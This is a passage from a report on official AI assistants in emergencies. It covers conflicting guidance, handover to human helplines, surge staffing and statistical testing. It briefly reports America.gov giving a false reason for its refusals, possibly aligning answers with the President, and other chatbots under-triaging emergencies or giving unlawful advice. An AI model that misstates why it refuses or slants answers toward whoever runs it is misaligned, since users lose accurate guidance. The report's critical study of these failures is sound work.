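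Within months of taking office, Kennedy dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed new ones, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics, according to Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*. The childhood schedule now recommends vaccines against hepatitis A and B, dengue and the respiratory virus RSV based on risk factors rather than routinely, and leaves parents to decide on flu and COVID-19 vaccines (Gounder (2026), in *On NPR*).

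John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts, had relied on the CDC for 30 years. He told Brown that it had "turned into a completely unreputable source of information". Many paediatricians say they can no longer refer families to it, and some have written their own guidance. Health departments have also begun to bypass the CDC on vaccines.

When official sources disagree, "official" has no single meaning. Suppose a state health department recommends a flu vaccine for every child while the CDC leaves the choice to parents. The state's assistant and America.gov could both answer only from official sources and still give a parent different advice. A rule to use only official sources would also exclude paediatricians, the people most parents would ask.

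Snyder's opinion shows how far trust has fallen in one practice, but an operator needs better evidence before telling the public that experts reject official advice. Published recommendations from specialist societies and health departments are more useful because people can compare them line by line with the CDC's.

### What the assistant could tell people

An operator can have its assistant give only the responsible authority's advice, give that advice and report serious disagreement with it, or decline to answer and refer people elsewhere. Each policy has some merit.

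#### Giving only the official advice

People in danger need one instruction, and the CDC's manual warns that people under stress miss nuances. Governments are also accountable for their advice, whereas nobody has given a language model the job of weighing their critics' objections. Some doctor objects to almost any health advice, so an assistant that reported every objection would make settled questions look open.

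The drawback is that when official advice is wrong, the assistant repeats the error to everyone. Failing to mention a serious dispute can also mislead people, since participants in Schneider and colleagues' experiments seemed to assume the evidence was good unless told otherwise.

Under this policy, the assistant must attribute advice to its source to be honest. "The CDC leaves the flu vaccine to parents" can be true even if the CDC is mistaken, but "children don't need a flu vaccine" is a medical claim. America.gov's answer on global warming, which Kinnard and colleagues quote, attributed the science properly by beginning "Federal climate-science pages say". When asked, the assistant must also not deny that experts disagree.

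Attributing a claim to its source is not always enough. In late 2025, an official assistant could have accurately told a parent, "The CDC's website says that vaccines may cause autism." The parent could still have come away believing something false, because a government service had repeated the claim without comment.

#### Reporting the disagreement

A parent who gets only the CDC's advice may hear the opposite from a paediatrician a week later and wonder why the assistant didn't mention the disagreement. Reporting it gives the parent a reason to ask the doctor now. The main practical objection is that somebody has to choose which disagreements to report. If the model chooses, it may pick a fringe group or invent a critic.

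The operator can reduce this problem by setting a test in advance. A disagreement could count as material if it meets all three of these conditions:

- following the other advice would change what the user does;
- a body with relevant responsibility or expertise, such as a health department or a specialist society, has published that advice;
- the body still stands by it.

The test would admit a specialist society's recommendation to give children the flu vaccine but not one doctor's social media post. One weakness is that it would also exclude the 239 scientists who disputed WHO's position on airborne spread in 2020, because they were not a body of this kind. An operator could also count public appeals by large numbers of specialists, though any threshold for the number would be somewhat arbitrary.

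The guidance record needs a field for material disagreement that gives the disagreeing body's name, its advice, the date and a link. The software can then insert these details into an answer word for word.

Reporting doubt could put people off a useful measure, as it did in the Spanish experiment on a fictional pandemic vaccine. But the effect probably depends on which side recommends the measure more strongly. If paediatricians recommend a vaccine more strongly than the government does, telling parents this may well lead more of them to vaccinate their children.

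The more serious difficulty is deciding who fills in the field. A department that has dismissed its advisers is unlikely to record their objections. Giving the job to the operator helps only a little in America.gov's case, because its operator, the General Services Administration, answers to the President, as does the CDC. An independent body, such as a national academy of medicine, would have more freedom but might take weeks to agree on wording, so it would do better to prepare entries on long-running disputes before an outbreak.

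#### Declining to answer

A government assistant has good reasons to stay out of politics. Ministers could otherwise use it for propaganda, and refusing to discuss whether the Health Secretary is doing a good job is fair to both parties. Questions about a person's treatment may also be better left to their doctor.

The policy works badly for facts and safety advice because it leaves people with nothing to act on and lets anyone remove an official answer by starting a political argument about it. A minister who disliked the mask advice could stop the assistant from giving it just by attacking the advice in public.

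If the assistant declines to answer, it should be honest about why. America.gov told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". An election result is an official record, not commentary, and the site gave that result to one of her colleagues the same morning. A more honest refusal would be: "The operator has instructed this service not to answer questions about past elections. The National Archives publishes the official results."

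In an emergency, an assistant should by default give the responsible authority's advice, attribute it, and report any material disagreement. If the authority has ordered people to leave at once, the answer should begin with that order alone and describe any dispute about it further down. The assistant can decline to give political opinions, but it should never withhold guidance that is in force.

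### Whether users can tell that an answer is restricted

America.gov's changing answers raised the suspicion that somebody in the administration had ordered it to stop contradicting the President. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The questions may have been close to the threshold at which the model refuses political questions, so chance determined whether it answered. Gemini and Grok may handle such questions differently. The site may also have reused stored answers, which can be kept for up to two hours, according to the site.

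Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could explain the pattern. She added that the site's guardrails could also be aligning its answers with what the President or his party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about those guardrails. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated".

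The refusals do not settle the matter. Lotz asked the site three sensitive questions that morning, an editor in New Jersey asked the same three, and the site refused every time. If the model refused such questions at random half the time, the chance of six refusals in a row would be 1 in 64, but if it refused them 90% of the time, the chance would be 53%. The six refusals also may not have been independent, because the site could have given the editor stored copies of earlier ones.

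The refusals used similar wording, and the assistant told Axios, Lotz's news outlet, that it did not provide political commentary, so its instructions very probably include a rule against it. The published evidence can't show when that rule was written or whether it was changed after the launch. The answers came back within hours, and the site went on correcting the inflation claim. This is consistent with officials adjusting the instructions several times in two days, and does not look like a firm order to protect the President.

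An ordinary user has much less information to check an answer against than a newsroom with colleagues in several states. Users can see when the assistant refuses to answer, but if the assistant were instructed to leave out a state health department's objection, its answer would look complete. Asking the assistant about its instructions doesn't help, since America.gov replied that it could not share them.

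The operator therefore has to disclose restrictions itself. It can publish a list of the subjects the assistant may not discuss, with the date of each rule and the office that ordered it, and link to the list from every refusal. It does not have to publish the whole system prompt, because parts of it might help people get around safeguards against abuse. The list should also include instructions to omit information, because users cannot detect those themselves.

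Dividing control between the responsible authority and the operator would give more protection. The authority should control the guidance and the operator should control the assistant's instructions, but neither should be able to use those instructions to alter or suppress guidance in force. If a minister wanted the assistant to stop advising people to wear masks, the health agency would have to issue new, dated guidance under its own name. The minister could still pressure the agency, but the public would see any resulting change to the guidance.

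Stored answers are a separate risk in an emergency. When the software deletes answers based on superseded guidance, it should also delete stored refusals.

### Conflicting isolation advice

In the example of the invented respiratory illness, since 9 March the national health agency has advised 10 days of isolation. Suppose that on 12 March one city's health department, which has the legal power to set isolation rules there, requires only 7 days for people who then test negative. It says openly that it did this because the city's hospitals are short of staff.

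A woman in the city fell ill on 6 March and tested negative on the 13th. On 14 March she asks the national government's official assistant, "Can I go out?" The city's rule allows it, but the national advice is to stay at home through 15 March. The three policies produce these answers:

| Policy | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Give only the national agency's advice | "The national health agency advises you to stay at home through 15 March." |
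| Report the disagreement | "The national health agency advises you to stay at home through 15 March, because some patients can infect others for up to 9 days. Your city's rule is shorter. It requires 7 days and a negative test, so you are allowed to go out now. The city says it shortened the period because its hospitals are short of staff. If you do go out, the national agency advises wearing a mask indoors." |
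| Decline and refer | "Official sources differ on this. Please contact your health department." |

The shortest complete answer gives her the more cautious advice. But if she has seen the city's notice, she can't tell whether the assistant knows about it, and she may assume the national advice is out of date. The refusal leaves her to phone around and resolve the disagreement between the two public bodies herself.

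The longer answer is better because it separates what she is allowed to do from what the national agency advises. The two statements are compatible, and she needs both if her employer wants her back that day. The answer also repeats the city's own explanation, so she won't mistake a staffing decision for a finding about how long people stay infectious. That matters to her because 14 March is her ninth day of illness.

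If the city had instead required 14 days, the assistant should have stated the legal rule first: "You must stay at home through 19 March under your city's rules." It could then have given the shorter national period and said clearly that this does not override the city's rule.

### Conflicting evacuation advice

An assistant has less room to explain a disagreement when the question is whether to evacuate. Suppose that at 15:00 a national flood agency advises everyone in a valley to stay indoors and go upstairs. At 15:40 the county sheriff orders people on Mill Street to leave. At 16:05 a Mill Street resident asks the national assistant which to follow.

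Choosing the more cautious advice does not help, because both instructions are meant to protect people and nobody can follow both. The guidance record settles it. It names the sheriff as the authority for evacuations in that county, and the order covers the resident's street. The assistant should answer:

"Leave now. At 15:40 the county sheriff ordered everyone on Mill Street to evacuate. The national flood agency's advice to stay upstairs was for the whole valley. On your street, follow the sheriff's order."

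The last two sentences are worth the extra seconds because without them, the resident might check the national page again and decide to stay. The software should also alert duty officers at both agencies, because the national page needs an exception for Mill Street and other residents may be reading it.

If the record does not show who decides on evacuations in an area, the model must not choose between conflicting instructions. The software should display both, with the issuer and time of each, and a phone number for the sheriff's office.

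## Handing over to people and emergency services

Several of the answers suggested so far end with a phone number. For the handover to work, somebody has to pick up, find out what the assistant has already told the caller, and be able to help. Singapore's government said that the official chatbot it was testing in August 2026 would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). That promise is harder to keep in an emergency, when thousands of people may want a human adviser within the same few hours.

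### When to stop answering alone

An assistant should hand over in any of these situations:

| Trigger | Example | Where the user should go |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | "Water is coming in and we can't get out" | The emergency number |
| Personal circumstances the guidance does not cover | A cancer patient asks whether the general isolation advice is enough | A nurse or other specialist |
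| Expired or conflicting guidance | Two pages give different shelter addresses | The authority that runs the shelters |
| Repeated misunderstanding | The user has rephrased the same question twice | A general adviser |
| A request for a person | "Let me talk to someone" | A general adviser, with no attempt to dissuade the user |

Immediate danger is the most important reason to hand over, and it is easy to miss because people may mention it in passing or play it down. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The chatbot recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52% of the emergencies and, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, more urgent care than necessary in 65% of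 the non-urgent cases. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but the odds of less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high in cases where the symptoms were played down (epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026)).

A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the format of the test also affected the results, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations may differ. Even so, an operator should not rely on a single model's judgement. Emergency services can approve a list of danger signs, such as being trapped or talking of suicide, and separate software can search every message for words that suggest them. A word search will miss unusual phrasing, so a second model should also look for the signs, and a match from either should be enough to trigger a handover.

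Personal circumstances are harder to detect because people do not know which details matter. In March 2020 England set up a separate COVID-19 phone line, whose staff had no clinical training and followed a script. *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, a report by the national patient safety investigator, HSSIB, found that the script had no questions about other illnesses. Each entry in the guidance record should therefore list the groups it does not cover, and the assistant should ask whether the person belongs to one of them before it gives the general advice.

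The other triggers need less judgement. Fifteen of the 77 people who tested Jennifer, a COVID-19 chatbot maintained by volunteer experts, said it did not fully understand them and they had to rephrase or give up. Handing over after two failed attempts seems reasonable. When a customer asks for a person, a Californian law will require businesses from 1 January 2027 to try to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or call back (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million (Lee, *Customer Service Wait Times*, 2026), so it does not apply to the state's own assistants. Its 15-minute limit, though reasonable for a refund, would be far too long in a flood.

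### Asking a question first

Sometimes a single question would show whether a handover is necessary, but models tend not to ask it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models partial accounts of people's symptoms. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or send the person for urgent care. When asking was right, the models did so in only 33.5% of cases, even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action. More often, they recommended care too soon. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the answers, so these results depend partly on its judgement.

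In one example from Hua and colleagues, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT replied with advice on sitting down and drinking water, then more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and finally several questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step. The warning signs should come before the questions, because someone who has one of them should not spend time answering, but such a long list is hard to use. An assistant could name the two or three most urgent signs in one sentence and then ask one question.

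### The order of actions

The answer should begin with whatever could save a life, then give the contact, and then say what the assistant can do in the meantime. In the example of the invented respiratory illness, suppose a man writes: "My mother has been ill for six days and can't finish a sentence. Is it still 10 days of isolation?" The assistant should answer:

"Call the emergency number now. Tell them your mother is too breathless to finish a sentence. She can leave isolation to go to hospital. Keep this chat open if you need help explaining her symptoms in another language."

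A call button should appear directly below the first sentence. The answer leaves out how long to isolate because that can wait, but it says she may leave the house. HSSIB found that strong messages about staying at home had discouraged some people from seeking help when they got worse, so an agency should include this exception in the isolation advice itself.

In a fire or flood, the assistant may need to tell people to move to safety before they call emergency services. "Get out now, then call" is better than keeping someone on the phone in a burning house.

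While a user with a less urgent problem waits to speak to an adviser, the assistant can keep the instruction on the screen and answer simple questions from the record. It can also draft a summary for the adviser, giving the user's location, the problem in the user's own words, when it began and what the assistant has advised. The user should be able to correct the summary before sending it.

The user's own words matter because details also get lost when people talk to each other. Dr C, a patient in one of HSSIB's cases, told a clinician by phone that his breath was "sometimes laboured". The clinician noted "No difficulties in breathing" and told him to call 999, the British emergency number, if he had any breathing problems. Dr C died of COVID-19 about two weeks later. HSSIB does not claim that a different note would have saved him.

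### Setting the threshold

If the assistant handed over every doubtful conversation, the people in real danger would wait behind everyone else. The operator therefore needs a threshold. Let p be the chance that a user has a serious need that the assistant would miss by answering alone. Let M be the cost of missing it, and H the cost of a handover, including the adviser's time and the user's wait. Answering alone costs p × M on average, and handing over costs H, so the assistant should hand over when:

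p × M > H, or p > H/M

If M is 500 and H is 4, in invented units, the threshold is 4/500, or 0.8%. At that level, the operator accepts 124 unnecessary handovers for each one that catches a serious need. Only the ratio of H to M matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life. But the authority, not the company that built the assistant, has to decide how many unnecessary calls to accept to prevent one missed emergency.

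Estimating p is difficult, and a model's own stated confidence is a poor guide. The operator can instead group past conversations by type and have clinicians or emergency staff review a sample of each. If they find 8 serious cases in 1,000 conversations, the estimate is 0.8%, but the true rate could easily be from about 0.3% to 1.6%. When a type of conversation is this close to the threshold and advisers are available, handing over is safer.

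The formula also assumes that a handover always reaches someone. If only a share a of callers get through, the benefit of handing over falls to p × a × M, and the threshold rises to H/(a × M). When half the callers get through, the threshold doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%. Users whose p is between those two values still need as much help as before, but the phone line has become a worse way to help them, so the operator has to offer another.

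### How many advisers a surge requires

Suppose an official assistant has 60,000 conversations a day and hands 3% of them, or 1,800, over to a helpline. If each operator can take 48 handovers a day, or one every ten minutes for eight hours, the helpline needs 38 operators (1,800/48 = 37.5). If an emergency brings ten times as many conversations and the same share need a person, the helpline needs 375 operators.

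With only the original 38 operators, about one handover in ten would get through. To match that capacity, the assistant would have to hand over 0.3% of conversations instead of 3%. Even on a normal day, 38 is a bare minimum, because the operators would be busy 99% of the time and a queue would form whenever several people called at once. Keeping 38 operators on duty every day, including weekends, would take about 53 employees if each works five days a week.

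Real phone lines have failed under much smaller increases. NHS 111, England's phone line for non-emergency health advice, received about 95,600 calls a day in March 2020, roughly double the 46,700 of a year earlier. Callers gave up after waiting more than 30 seconds on 38.7% of calls, up from 2.4% a year earlier, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 Minimum Data Set, England, March 2020* (2020). HSSIB estimates that the service answered only about half the calls. The BBC's *Covid vulnerable not always assessed by NHS 111 early in pandemic* reports the NHS's own figure of more than two million answered calls, which would be about two-thirds, but the two counts may treat the separate COVID-19 line differently.

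The overload was short. The share of abandoned calls fell to 12.3% in April (NHS England, *NHS 111 Minimum Data Set, England, April 2020*, 2020) and 3.3% in May (NHS England, *NHS 111 Minimum Data Set, England, May 2020*, 2020). An operator therefore needs reserve staff it can call in quickly more than a large permanent workforce. England had dormant contracts for an influenza pandemic, which let it open the first COVID-19 call centre within a week and recruit nearly 6,000 advisers. But a flood may be over in a week, so a flood line needs reserve staff who are already trained.

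During nine days of flooding in Texas in July 2025, nearly 80,000 people called the helpline of FEMA, the US disaster agency. FEMA failed to answer 58% of the calls, and 78% at the peak, when callers who got through waited an average of 61 minutes (E&E News' *FEMA said it answered phone during Texas floods*). E&E News reported that the agency's acting head had told Congress that "the vast majority of phone calls were answered". FEMA is now planning a virtual assistant to reduce waiting times, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. It could answer questions about forms and deadlines, but some callers would still need a person.

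### When the line does not answer

Vincenzo, a 62-year-old man with diabetes, fell ill with COVID-19 in March 2020. He and his family made nine calls to NHS 111 in ten days, six of which never reached an adviser. On 22 March a clinician told him to call his family doctor if he got worse. When the family did so, the practice told them to call NHS 111. They called 999 on 26 March, and he died in hospital on 1 April. His case is one of four that HSSIB chose to illustrate problems families had described, so it doesn't show how often services sent callers back to each other. An operator can prevent this by confirming in advance that each service on its referral list will accept the people its assistant refers.

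The software should treat a handover as complete only when a person has answered. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, New York City has similarly proposed requiring businesses to log reaching a person separately from joining a queue. The commentary points out that such a log still would not show whether the person solved the problem.

If nobody answers, the assistant should do the following:

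1. Repeat the instruction that matters most, and name the signs that mean the user should stop waiting and call the emergency number.
2. Give the current waiting time, or say that it is unknown.
3. Offer a call back, or another route such as a walk-in centre.
4. Check on the user at a stated time, if the user agrees.

England's COVID-19 script did the first of these well. It warned callers that the transfer could take a long time and told anyone who became too breathless to speak in sentences to "put the phone down and call 999". People waiting for a call back need the same warning. Ali, a 66-year-old patient in HSSIB's report, waited 12 hours for his first call from a clinician and 6 hours for his second.

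Wording can also discourage people from calling back. On 30 March 2020, NHS 111 stopped telling callers with milder symptoms that "the problem can be safely looked after at home" and began telling them that "the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home". The new sentence was arguably more honest about the shortage, but some people understood it as a request not to call again. An assistant can be honest about a shortage and still encourage people to call back, for example by saying, "The line is very busy. If she gets worse, call again or call 999. You will not be wasting anyone's time."

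The operator should order the queue by urgency, not arrival. During the Texas floods, FEMA put people applying for aid ahead of those asking about existing cases. That rule makes sense for aid, but a helpline dealing with immediate danger needs to rank callers by risk. People calling only because a page is unclear can wait for a written reply.

The emergency number is different because there may be no better service to send people to. Emergency services should write the advice for when their line is busy, and the operator should have it in the record in advance.

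### Reporting problems to the agency

Helpline staff cannot answer a question that the agency has not answered. In England, the media began reporting on 18 May 2020 that loss of taste or smell was a symptom of COVID-19. NHS 111's software did not include it until 22 May, so until then advisers would have told callers with that symptom that it was not a sign of the disease. Transferring those callers to another adviser with the same software would not have helped. The assistant has to report such problems to the agency and tell users that it has done so.

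| What the assistant finds | What it reports | How fast | What users read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question no guidance answers | Typical wordings, the number of people asking and where they are | Within an hour if it affects safety, otherwise daily | "The agency has not published advice on this. We have sent it the question." |
| Contradictory pages | Both passages, their dates and their owners | At once if people could act on either | Both versions, unless the record shows which applies |
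| Signs of a new hazard | What people describe, with times and places | At once, by phone to a duty officer | The emergency number and any general safety advice in the record |

For loss of smell, the assistant should have said that the symptom was not on the official list and that the list might be incomplete.

Signs of a new hazard can be misleading. People ask about a symptom when they have it, but also when they have just heard about it on the news, so a rise in questions is more informative before any news coverage than after it. Software that watches 2,000 topics, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unusual rise on any given day, will also raise an average of two false alarms a day. For an illness, an epidemiologist should look at the pattern first. For a smell of gas, three reports from one street are enough to wake somebody up. The assistant should not announce the hazard itself in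 either case.

#### What Jennifer's volunteers did

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2023) describe a working version of this process in *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing*. They launched the chatbot Jennifer on 8 March 2020 and recruited 159 scientists and professionals to maintain it. Administrators regularly exported the questions Jennifer could not answer. A curator with relevant expertise researched each question and wrote an answer, a second volunteer checked the answer, and a third tried to retrieve it by wording the question differently. An administrator then made a final check and released it.

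Over six months, people asked Jennifer 2,982 questions, and it answered 76% of them. In a later experiment, 77 people used both Jennifer and a search engine to answer difficult questions about COVID-19. They got 69% right with Jennifer and 52% with the search engine. By then, though, the volunteers had written more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, so the result does not show how useful Jennifer was in its first weeks, when people knew least.

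The work was hard to sustain. Most volunteers were active only in the first three months, and one administrator spent about 20 hours a week on coordination from March well into May. Curators also found it nearly impossible to keep up with new findings. Yet the service received only about 17 questions a day, and it failed to answer about four of them. An official assistant with 60,000 conversations could have thousands of unanswered questions a day, so its software would have to group similar ones before anyone reads them. It also needs paid staff whose duties continue after public interest fades.

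This work can also shorten the phone queue. If a third of the 1,800 daily handovers in the earlier example came from one gap in the guidance, an approved answer filling that gap would free the equivalent of 12.5 operators.

People also told Jennifer that they were scared or had lost their jobs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a human expert could sometimes step in. The assistant should at least offer a support line, though not everyone who is scared needs an expert.

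#### What the assistant's own records leave out

*Delivering actionable infodemic insights and recommendations for the COVID-19 pandemic response* (Purnat, Ishizumi and colleagues, 2022) describes how WHO analysed social media, news and other sources every week to identify people's main concerns and inform its response. *Infodemic Signal Detection During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Purnat, Vacca and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method for finding information voids, which are subjects people ask about but can find little good information on. A weekly analysis would have been too slow for the four-day gap in May 2020. An assistant can count unanswered questions hourly, but only from its own users.

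If an assistant receives no questions from a district, the people there may be well informed or may have no signal. Agencies therefore need other sources too. *Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany*, on the work of the national public health institute, recommends combining online conversations with offline sources. UNICEF's offices in Kenya, Malawi and three other African countries also gathered questions online and offline (*Social Listening in Eastern and Southern Africa*).

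### Users who cannot use the phone line

A handover that depends on a phone call doesn't work for people who have no phone, cannot hear or speak well, or don't share a language with the adviser. Families told HSSIB that limited English in one case and neurodivergence in another may have affected how the patient communicated with NHS 111. Phone assessment relies heavily on speech. Dr C's clinician remarked that he did not sound short of breath. A language expert who reviewed the recorded calls thought advisers relied too much on patients' descriptions of their breathing.

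The adviser should be able to join the chat and type to users who are deaf or have speech difficulties. The assistant should never make anyone call a voice line to arrange this. It should ask about language and other needs before the user joins a queue, so that an interpreter is there when the call begins. It can also translate the summary for the adviser. The adviser should see the original beside the translation, because a mistranslated symptom could send an ambulance to the wrong case first. People who find long or indirect questions difficult may do better with one concrete question at a time, such as "Can she walk to the door?"

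Someone using a library computer or a borrowed phone needs a place to go for help in person. FEMA lets people text a postcode to find the nearest recovery centre. The assistant should give the centre's address and today's opening hours, with a short code that lets staff retrieve the summary. GAO reports that FEMA's door-to-door teams have also registered more than 52,000 applicants in recent disasters, although FEMA has since reduced its presence outside fixed centres. For someone who cannot travel, the assistant should therefore offer to request a visit only if a local team has confirmed that it can make one.

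## Testing the assistant, correcting its errors and answering for them

Reporters found the errors in Cal Fire's chatbot, SARAH and America.gov after all three had opened to the public. An operator can find many such errors before launch by testing the assistant on a past emergency. The operator can also limit the harm from the rest by deciding in advance who may switch the assistant off, who corrects its answers and who is liable for them.

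### Replaying past changes in guidance

In a replay, the operator takes a private copy of the assistant, loads the guidance record as it stood on a past date, and sets the assistant's clock to that date. Testers ask questions, then move forward a day at a time, adding each new entry at the time the authority issued it. For the invented respiratory illness, the replay would run from 3 March until a few days after 9 March. Testers would ask extra questions just before and after 09:00 on 9 March, because an outdated copy of the guidance would show up then.

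Real emergencies make realistic tests, but most models were trained on text about them. A model asked for the mask advice as of 1 March 2020 may give April's advice, or it may give the right answer from its training even though retrieval has failed. The operator should therefore test with a mix of real changes in guidance, invented changes, and changes made after the model's training cutoff. Invented guidance must stay in the private copy, with every entry marked as a test.

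| Condition | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change of guidance | Asks just before and just after a new entry takes effect | Old advice after the change, new advice before it, or a missing condition |
| Several wordings | Asks about "isolation", "quarantine" and "staying off work", with spelling mistakes | Different advice for the same situation |
| Several languages | Asks in every language the service offers | Advice that differs from the English version |
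| Quiet day | Asks about danger when there is no warning | Invented urgency, or the word "safe" |
| Feed cut off | Disconnects the warning feed while a warning is active | Any answer that implies there is no danger |

The wording of questions deserves a lot of the testers' time, since Cal Fire's chatbot couldn't handle the term "go bag". In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported a randomised study in which slight changes to a question sometimes dramatically changed chatbots' health advice (quoted in Crooks and Liars, 2026).

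An official first has to write the correct answer for each date, which is slow but often reveals that the guidance itself is unclear. People should then label the assistant's answers. Two people who did not build the assistant can each label every answer, using definitions written before the test, and a third can settle their disagreements.

The British government has published more about its testing than most. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the assistant 26,000 questions over two pilots, and that staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the first pilot alone. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The standard was strict, and many of the answers marked inaccurate had dealt with only part of a question. Even so, 90% would be far too low for evacuation advice, and an average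 over tax, benefits and visas is of little use in predicting how the assistant would handle a flood.

The Government Digital Service also scores completeness and consistency separately from accuracy. Each new version is meant to improve at least one of six criteria without making the others worse. For emergency use, an operator should add a criterion for whether the advice was in force when the assistant answered.

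### How many tests are enough

Suppose an assistant fails in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests with no failures | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
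|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 66 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top two rows match results without failures in the weather-alert replay. It takes about 300 tests without a failure to support a claim that the assistant fails less than 1% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day could still give up to 100 wrong ones.

The operator needs 473 tests to support the same claim if it accepts one failure, and 628 if it accepts two. It has to choose the number of tests beforehand. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and decides to continue to 473. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If engineers fix the fault, the operator has to restart the count with new questions, because the fix may work only for the question that failed.

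These figures also assume that the tests are independent, but ten wordings of the same question are not independent tests. A rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per question and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 questions in ten wordings each and ρ at 0.5, the 300 tests count as only about 55 independent tests, and passing all of them shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 5%. It is better to test 300 different situations and vary the wording and language among them.

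Each group that matters needs its own 300 tests. If only 30 of the tests were in Spanish and the assistant passed every one, its failure rate among Spanish speakers could still be nearly 10%.

Labellers also miss some failures. If they catch only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 tests with no failures found rises from 1% to 1.25%. A program that searches for fixed phrases may detect far fewer failures.

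A tester who asks a question only once may pass a chatbot that usually gets it wrong. In The Markup's March 2024 investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, ten of the news organisation's staff asked New York City's MyCity chatbot whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers. It told all ten that buildings did not have to, which is wrong in New York. If the answers were independent, ten wrong out of ten implies that the chatbot was wrong at least 74% of the time. Yet it had once given a Markup reporter the right answer, and it also answered correctly for Quartz, another news outlet.

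### When to test again

A test result applies only to one combination of model, instructions, software and guidance. Operators must change models regularly because developers retire old ones, and a model that is better on average may be worse at one of the tasks in the table. Adding a single sentence to the instructions can also change behaviour a lot, as the quiet-day results in the weather replay showed. The operator should rerun the full set of tests after any change of model, instructions or retrieval software.

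Guidance changes too often in an emergency to run a larger test for every change. When a new entry goes into the record, the software can instead test the assistant with about 30 questions on that topic before the entry takes effect, and again a minute afterwards. If all 30 answers are free of errors, that only shows that the failure rate is probably below about 10%, but the test will catch the worst faults, such as an old page that is still in the collection.

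The tests go out of date too, because the right answer on 8 March is wrong on 10 March. ODI, the British institute releasing the CitizenQuery benchmark, plans to refresh it regularly and to add Welsh. Engineers who see the same questions every week will also start to tune the assistant to them, so the operator should keep some questions hidden from the engineers. The Government Digital Service refuses to make fixes aimed at specific questions because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

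Specialists outside government will test the assistant whether or not its operators ask them to. In July 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group reported that GOV.UK Chat could help point people to the right page, but its effectiveness and accuracy might be limited (Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026)). Groups like this know which mistakes hurt the people they help, so operators would do well to let them test a private copy before launch.

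### Finding errors in a live service

Reading a random sample of answers usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If 200 of a day's 10,000 answers are wrong, someone who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If only 20 are wrong, the chance drops to 18%. For emergency topics, the software should therefore also ask the live assistant a fixed set of questions every few minutes, compare the answers with the record, and alert a duty officer if they differ.

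Comparing services can reveal errors that each operator has missed. In March 2020, two reporters from STAT, a health news outlet, entered the same symptoms (fever, sore throat and a runny nose) into eight COVID-19 symptom checkers (*8 chatbots reply to 'do I have Covid-19?'*, 2020). The CDC's checker advised them to start home isolation immediately and contact a health care provider within 24 hours. Buoy Health's checker, supposedly based on CDC guidelines, rated the risk of a serious infection as "low right now".

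Some of the differences were legitimate, because some checkers were meant to estimate risk and others to identify who should be tested. The travel questions are better evidence of outdated guidance. Every checker's questions covered China and Iran, but the Cleveland Clinic's included only one European country, Italy, while Buoy's included any country in Europe. After STAT enquired, the clinic added the United Kingdom, Ireland and the 26 countries of the Schengen area. Buoy's chief executive blamed a "discrepancy in time" and promised to adopt the CDC's screening rules. Both organizations responded well, but only after an outsider noticed the problem.

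Services that agreed with each other could still have been wrong. The scoping review *A Digital-First Health Care Approach to Managing Pandemics* found only one study of how well symptom checkers screen people. That study covered the national checkers of Singapore, Japan, the United States and Britain, and all four sometimes gave the wrong advice. The American and British checkers often told simulated patients with possible severe COVID-19 to stay at home.

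*Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* (2020) compared ten checkers on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The CDC's checker scored 0.30 when "medium risk" counted as a positive result. Symptoma's checker scored highest, at 0.83, but Symptoma employed the researchers, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. That conflict of interest less easily explains the wide spread in the other nine checkers' scores.

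### Suspending a topic or the whole service

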